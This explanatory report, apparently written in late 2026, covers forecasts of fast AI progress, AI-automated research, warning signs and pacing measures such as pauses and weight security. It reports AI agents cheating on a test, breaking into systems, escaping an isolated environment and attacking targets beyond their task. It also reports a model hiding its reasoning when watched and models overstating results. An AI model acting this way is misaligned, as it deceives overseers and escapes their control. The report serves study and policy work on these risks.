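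The Hugging Face incident partly supports Korman. The company's security team and its own AI agents detected the break-in, and people had time to argue about what to do next. But OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no plan to take over anything, so the incident provides little evidence about Yudkowsky's irretrievable case, in which an AI behaves well until it can win.

Korman and Shapira also disagree about who would stop a dangerous system. Shapira sees nobody at the AI companies with an emergency off switch. Korman replies that someone at another company might raise the alarm and that the president could, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. He thinks humanity would easily defeat "a country of Einsteins in a data center". Shapira asks him to imagine a billion such minds running ten times as fast. Korman accepts that AI could do serious harm, but says Shapira still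 has to persuade him that people couldn't reverse it.

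## How likely fast progress is and how much warning it would give

Zack Korman expects people to notice a dangerous AI system in time to stop it. Whether a government should count on that depends on how likely fast progress is and how likely a usable warning is to come first. By the end of 2026, people had much more evidence about both than a year earlier.

### What the forecasts are about

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In November 2026, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo compared their expectations for AI progress on a podcast. Their host says they disagree mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo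 at more than 50%.

Erdil doubts one version of the loop, in which AI learns to use a fixed stock of computers and data so much better that ten years of progress takes about six months. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence can't support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. In March, he had given a very similar milestone only a 28% chance of happening by January 2029.

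The loop runs away only if AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose the first step of progress takes 12 months, each step makes research $s$ times as fast, and each new step needs $h$ times as much work as the last. Step number $n$ then takes

$$12\left(\frac{h}{s}\right)^{n-1}\ \text{months.}$$

If $s$ is 2 and the steps don't get harder, they take 12, 6 and 3 months, and any number of them would fit into two years. If $s$ is still 2 but each step needs three times as much work as the last, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI keeps helping more. A real loop would eventually run short of something, such as computing power, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far it would get before then.

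Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave a figure between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's, but for a much shorter period. Patel (2026) asked him about the danger over the coming year in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published eleven days before the debate. Christiano saw about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. In the recording of his Hinton Lectures that he and Wiblin released the same month, Christiano said that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases could supply such a number, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

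In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel about a different milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts, which gave much later dates. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions.

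| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion, with AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | The same | More than 50% | None stated |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | About 1 in 3 | Companies do not slow down |
| Median expert on the panel | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It happens this century |
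| Median superforecaster on the panel | The same | 2047 | It happens this century |

Christiano's figure is closer to Kokotajlo's than it looks. If the chance were 1 in 3 in each of two years, the chance over both would be $1 - (2/3)^2$, or 56%. But planners also have to allow for a slowdown. A 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out superintelligence within the year would reduce the 1 in 3 to 23%.

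The panel's medians don't directly contradict any of these figures. AI could surpass the best experts in most fields and still fail the panel's test because one occupation remained hard to automate. A late median is also compatible with a substantial early chance, as Erdil's forecast shows. His median for full automation is 2040. If full automation and the explosion were the same event, his forecast would have its probability rising by nearly 10 percentage points a year before 2029 and by fewer than 3 a year over the following decade. He thinks the loop may well take off soon, but that the wait could be long if it doesn't.

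Fast progress is therefore unlikely on Erdil's estimate but more likely than not on Kokotajlo's. Patel reports that both men think the difference is not huge, and that either figure warrants a sensible plan. In the worked example for the expected-loss rule, preparation broke even at a probability of 6.7%, far below both estimates.

### How much research AI can do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the most detailed published figures on how much of the company's own research can be done by AI. It estimates how often coding agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, grouped by how long a person would have needed. For tasks of two to four hours, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only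 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These were real assignments, so they are better evidence about research than a benchmark. But the researchers chose what to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave better agents harder work.

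In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a sceptical conclusion from the same data. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is known for a chart of "time horizons", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks had suggested about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

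A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. In April the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo expected METR's time horizon to double every four months. At that rate, the time horizon on real work would reach today's benchmark figure in about 20 months. Naam replies that OpenAI's in-house figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October. The 80% standard is demanding for research, where a person can often discard a failed attempt and run the agent again. It suits work that nobody will check, as full automation would require.

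The work left to humans limits how much even excellent agents can speed up a project. If AI did half of a team's work instantly, the team would finish twice as fast. For the team to finish ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists tasks that resist automation and computing power as possible constraints. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

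People still mostly choose what to try. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

The research group Epoch AI tested this ability directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. A test built around one method can't establish how inventive AI is in general,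 but it is evidence that companies could not have handed all their research to these models. It also fits the pattern at OpenAI, where agents were good at carrying out ideas that people had supplied.

### How fast the models are improving

AI could speed up research considerably without having original ideas. If it is doing so, models should be improving faster than they used to. One measure of improvement is the loss in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If the model gives the token that comes next a probability of $p_i$, its loss is the average of $-\ln p_i$ over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, which is what a model would score if it gave every correct token a 37% chance. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

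OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

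The bend in the curve is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. A forum writer, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten when the stored-up ideas run out. Toby Ord worries that the shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it but can't rule it out.

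Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the later model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. In November, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's internal version of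 the index has shown a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule of thumb, those rates would multiply the time horizon by about seven and ten each year, respectively. The index therefore shows very rapid progress but only a modest acceleration at OpenAI.

Anthropic appears to have accelerated more. METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed employees over 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence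 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a lot on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR and the economists could both be partly right, because a company can also spend more on things other than training compute, such as staff, data and small experiments.

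Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, most of the gain on individual tasks did not carry over to producing finished models, as one would expect if people still had to do the slowest parts. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

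Cotra (2026) writes in a personal article, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling can't show whether the acceleration will compound, because that depends on how much harder the next step is. The evidence from Anthropic makes it hard to dismiss the chance of the loop as negligible, but it is compatible with both Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50%, because the two disagree about what happens after the first doubling.

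### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of disasters and technical advances. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems built by OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

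The medal doesn't prove the 2.3% forecast was wrong, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 2.3% to many unrelated events would see about one in 43 of them happen. But it should change how much people trust different forecasters. If one gave the medal a 2.3% chance and another gave it 30%, someone who had trusted them equally should now think the second is 13 times as likely to have had the better model of AI progress.

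Repeated surprises are much harder to excuse than a single one. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events and five or more happen, either the forecaster is badly calibrated or a roughly 1-in-600 event has occurred. The tournament offers some evidence of a pattern, since the superforecasters also gave only 7% to 20% to the scores that AI reached by mid-2025 on three other tests. These surprises were related, though, because a single advance, such as training models to reason at length, can raise scores on every test at once. Four of them may therefore be little more evidence of bad calibration than one.

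Specialists have been surprised too. In late 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems on which the best model scored about 2%. A little over a month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%, as Obsolete's *We are in a New Paradigm of AI Progress* describes. Buck Shlegeris had expected that to take more than a year. The mathematician Terence Tao had said that the hardest problems would resist AI for several years, and a score of 25% doesn't refute that.

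People who expected very fast progress have overestimated its speed. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*. At that pace, an event 24 months away in the scenario would take about 37 months to arrive. Naam calculates that the real research tasks AI can now do are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how soon AI would pass a given test, while some have overestimated how soon higher scores would lead to practical work. A planner should therefore expect AI to pass the next benchmark early, without assuming that everything else will follow on the same schedule. The record on the speed of AI research is short, but it suggests faster progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed research up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that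 METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

### Whether 2026 brought a usable warning

With the invented costs used earlier for the waiting rule, waiting was better only if the chance of a usable warning exceeded about 71%.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a lower figure in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He estimates a 50% chance that a warning shot will happen before AI passes the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He defines a warning shot as an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the arrival of COVID did.

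We might expect a warning shot because current systems fail in bizarre and uncoordinated ways. One of them might be capable enough to do something terrible but too erratic to wait until it could get away with it. Even a rational AI might risk acting early if it expected its developers to replace it soon. However, people will probably be slow to give erratic systems control of anything dangerous, and companies can dismiss small failures as ordinary bugs. A superintelligence might also appear in a laboratory before AI controls much of the outside world, and it would know to wait.

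Alexander's 50% estimate covers both slow and fast progress, though a warning is less likely if progress is fast. It also includes warnings that come too late to be useful. Based on the earlier figures, then, someone who shares his view should prepare now.

The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 were not a warning shot by this standard, but some people did change what they were doing in response, most readily those who were already paying attention. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew fastest after the Hugging Face incident. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

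Christiano regards the whole period as a warning. In his lectures, he said the previous three to six months had looked roughly as he would expect shortly before something really bad happened. Whether that warning leaves enough time depends on the forecast. If companies fully automate AI research during 2027, the July incidents came about five to 17 months beforehand. That might be long enough to improve the monitoring of AI agents, but not to finish a three-year project. If Erdil's median of 2040 is right, the incidents came more than 13 years beforehand.

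### What outsiders can see

Some warnings exist only as internal company figures. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

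A warning that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2 is easy to miss or explain away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that review on 5 November, just over 16 weeks later. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would by then have made progress that used to take more than seven months. In May, METR (2026) had warned in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration.

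Someone who studied only the public models could reasonably have missed the change. Mowshowitz writes that those models were consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, and that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models Anthropic had not released. The company finished training three of those between July and October. The best models are also hard to measure because they now solve some of the hardest tasks in the tests, as Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are nearly four doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at the rate Kokotajlo assumed.

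METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since a warning that helped everyone accelerate would leave less time to act on it. But that concern would not prevent Anthropic from showing the evidence to a government in confidence.

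In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in December in response to OpenAI's, and remarked that companies rarely share such data. But a loss curve doesn't show what a model will be able to do. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began producing one important result after another. OpenAI says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be or whether the company is testing for them.

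## What companies and governments have done to prepare

A warning is useful only if people have prepared measures they can carry out in the time it leaves them. After the break-ins of July 2026, researchers and companies proposed many such measures, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work. The measures differ greatly in how long they take to set up, what people give up if fast progress never comes, and how much they achieve if it does.

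### Twenty-three low-regret measures

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI research, which means limiting its speed. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter's claims in August. It found real evidence that companies were moving towards full automation of their research, but much weaker evidence about how far this would accelerate AI and how dangerous the result would be. It recommended 23 preparations anyway, and wanted each of them to:

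1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or be useful anyway, if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

A measure that meets the third criterion can pass the expected-loss rule even if fast progress is quite unlikely. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They don't need to be certain, because most of their recommendations only make pacing possible.

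None of the criteria concerns lead time, and the institute seldom estimates it.

| Measure | Time to put in place | Cost | Benefit if progress is slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | No estimate | At least $84 million a year | Officials understand AI better |
| Use AI to patch open-source software | 3 years | No estimate | Fewer break-ins of any kind |
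| Build an early-warning system for new pathogens | No estimate | $80 million a year | Earlier notice of natural pandemics |
| Develop ways to verify how data centres use their chips | No estimate | Tens of millions for one ideal test cluster | Companies can check that rivals keep shared security rules |

CAISI would have 184 staff, some of them working inside the AI companies. Those staff could see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, which would make a usable warning more likely. The institute also wants CAISI to have a direct line to the White House or the cabinet, because the staff's findings would achieve little if senior officials ignored them. Current law gives officials little help. California and New York require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither state's law would have made OpenAI disclose the July incident. The FRONTIER Act,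 a bill before Congress since July, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Patching software is worth doing whatever happens, but there is little time to do it. The institute expected Chinese organisations to have a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, about four months after it wrote. It also estimates that AI's hacking abilities double every five months, so they would double about seven times during a three-year programme. The people running the programme would have to start with the most important software and hope that their own AI tools improved as quickly as the attackers'. A related proposal would provide the kind of lasting fix that lc wanted for fingerd by having AI translate hundreds of millions of lines of code into Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors.

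Verification matters most if governments ever want to limit AI by agreement. An inspector might measure a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work it does, or rerun a small sample of its computations to check them against what its owner declared. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on such methods. The institute proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for breaking the agreements without getting caught. The contest would apply the security mindset by revealing weaknesses in the methods before a real agreement depended on them.

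The recommendations on electricity and data centres are harder to defend as preparation for fast progress. A new transmission line takes about ten years to plan, permit and build, so a project that started in 2027 would finish around 2037. On Kokotajlo's spring figures, there was a 76% chance that AI would match the top human experts before then. Extra power might also help AI reach that level sooner. The institute answers that more computing power would preserve the US lead over China and that a country with a longer lead can be more cautious, but this works only if the companies use the lead to be more cautious.

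The institute estimates that the US leads China in AI by about eight months. It thinks tighter export controls on chips, together with measures to stop Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models, might extend that lead to more than two years in the best case. If fast progress never came, chipmakers would still have lost sales, and relations with China might be worse.

### Protecting a model from theft

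A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards. In 2024 the research institute RAND described five levels of protection against theft. A company at Level 1 can stop amateurs, one at Level 3 can stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at Level 5 can stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

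The Institute for Progress judged that AI companies could not yet prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights. It wants government agencies and RAND to agree on guidelines for security Levels 4 and 5 and build a prototype. The migration to post-quantum encryption, by contrast, already has standards and deadlines.

The highest level of security needs secure hardware, buildings and staff as well as better software, so companies can't reach it quickly after a warning. If it takes five years and work starts in January 2027, the protection would be ready in January 2032. On Kokotajlo's spring figures, the chance that AI as good as the top experts would arrive before then is between 28% and 63%. A company that waited two years for clearer evidence wouldn't have this protection until 2034.

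RAND estimates that a small secure data centre would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million. Even $345 million is less than 0.5% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November. A bigger drawback than the price may be that strict security slows everybody's work, as Jack Clark feared. A small facility avoids much of this slowdown because a company would have to move only its most dangerous models there. It could also be ready sooner than full protection, and would be a safer place to test models that might try to escape.

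According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, replaced some outside software with its own, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The restricted environments seem more important than the fixes, because a count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain.

### Promises that depend on a measurement

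The Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI draw up "if-then" commitments, which are promises to act if a measurement reaches an agreed level. If AI research passed a risk threshold, the government would consider moving researchers and computing power away from automated AI research and into safety work, defences and practical uses of existing models. People who doubt that fast progress is coming may be reluctant to pay for precautions now but willing to make such a promise, which they can accept more easily than a pause because they expect never to have to keep it.

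InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, to require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each of a series of limits. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale. For such limits to work, the measurements behind them have to track how dangerous a model is. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

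In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would be good but less good than other ways of pacing. One of their objections is that companies could cheat by making a model bad at predicting tokens that contain the letter Z, since a model could be extremely capable without ever using that letter. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of $e^{-200}$. Each would have a loss of 200, so together they would add 0.2 to the average loss. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then score about 0.88 and appear to be well within the limit.

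A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. At the pace METR measured before February 2026, a company would take 11 months to get from a loss of 0.70 to 0.68, the range in which OpenAI's chief scientist expects new abilities. At the pace since then, it would take less than seven weeks. A threshold that seemed to leave plenty of time when it was set can therefore become useless if progress accelerates, even though it was meant to detect that acceleration. Seven weeks may be enough to stop a training run, but it is far too short to build a secure data centre or invent a way of verifying a treaty. This means triggers can replace early action only for measures that are quick or already finished.

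A company must also be willing to keep its safety commitments when they become expensive. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if its models outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. By June, its pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, which the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* called "a pledge that never has to be kept".

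OpenAI's rules have a similar exception, which since 2025 has allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer everyone to slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.

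The case for these exceptions is reasonable, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But they remove the protection when it matters most, with several companies close to a dangerous capability and none trusting the others to stop. A binding rule for all of them would solve this problem if somebody could check that they were obeying it.

### The pauses of 2026

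Despite these incentives, both companies slowed down. Altman said the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment and that OpenAI was moving resources into safety.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation.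 These measures came from short pauses, and they would help contain a model that behaved as the July agents did, whether or not progress is fast.

The pauses did less to establish whether the models were safe. Rodriguez says OpenAI's new model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

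By September, Dario Amodei had become convinced that his industry was moving too fast. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he believed this because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because the July agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models could teach them far more. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

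On 30 November Amodei announced a much shorter delay, of at least six weeks. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had already moved dozens of people into security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100.

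The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than 1% of the extra year that Amodei hoped for. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company may start in January with better methods than it had in November. Other companies can also carry on. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the delay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough.

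That estimate covers only how long the delay postpones the danger. It leaves out any benefit from what Anthropic's staff do in the meantime, and six weeks of work on weight security may help more than the three-day postponement. The estimate also weakens the most common objection to the delay, that it helps China. If dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later, China gains about that much time.

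Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knows when it meant to start and decides when its safeguards are good enough. In support of the company's account, Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Investors don't seem to have minded. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day regardless of what Amodei wrote.

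### A speed limit and who would enforce it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress for laws that would bind every leading company. The laws would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies, and would limit how quickly AI can improve itself. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

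A waiting period has the most effect when progress is fastest. In the earlier example of a runaway loop, the first three steps took 12, 6 and 3 months, and later steps would have been even shorter. Adding a 90-day wait to each step would lengthen the first three to about 15, 9 and 6 months, and no later step could take less than three. With a 14-day wait, a company could still fit as many as 26 steps into a year. In practice, a wait would slow the loop less than this because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the loop never starts, the rule would be a small burden, since a company that releases one new model a year would hardly notice a three-month wait for one use of it.

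Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day rule and decides for itself what counts as safety research. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes such evaluators but writes that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will have any enforcement power, and expects that a company could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much if it wanted to.

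Others worry that the regulator would have too much power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep out new competitors. His objection is an example of the security mindset applied to the safeguard itself, and the institute's fifth criterion exists for the same reason. The objection is strongest against powers that leave a lot to an official's judgement. An agency that can extend one company's wait and not another's could favour a friend of the government, but it would have much less opportunity to do so if the wait were fixed for everyone.

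### Whether China would overtake

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. How much a slowdown would help China depends on how China keeps up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. These companies train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work.

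If American companies delayed each new model's release by another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead, though according to the article it would probably not eliminate it. The argument is strongest for slowdowns of several months. A follower that got close enough would have to advance without American models to learn from, but nothing would stop it from eventually doing so.

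Lifland thinks a slowdown of several months would be far too short. He expects it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk from superintelligence very small, much longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

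### Stopping until the secrets are safe

Paul Christiano proposes a step between Anthropic's delay and a worldwide treaty. He would halt algorithmic progress, the discovery of better ways to train and run AI, until companies can protect their secrets. The summary introducing his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), gives a broader reason to slow down now: to put in place the security, governance and risk management that would let people slow down later, when it matters most.

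Better methods are very valuable, and they are easy to steal because an employee can carry one in their head. The Institute for Progress says that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI may be falling at least tenfold each year, and that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Stealing a year of unpublished improvements could therefore cancel out the American advantage. As long as theft is this easy, a company that races ahead may also speed up its rivals, and will find it harder to stop at the dangerous moment.

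If AI companies are within a year or two of automating their research, the halt's main advantage is that it could start much sooner than new security could be ready. The halt would have large downsides if they are further away. By the institute's figure, a one-year halt would leave AI about ten times as expensive to train as it would otherwise have been. It would also delay any medicines and other benefits from better models. People could still use existing models, and companies could still find new uses for them.

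Enforcement would be difficult because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity but can't easily tell whether a researcher has had a good idea. The line between a new method and an ordinary repair is also unclear, since OpenAI's engineers would presumably have to keep fixing their software. China would not be obliged to stop, although it would have fewer new American methods to copy. If restarting requires protection against the most capable states, the halt could last for years, and someone would need to define in advance how much security is enough.

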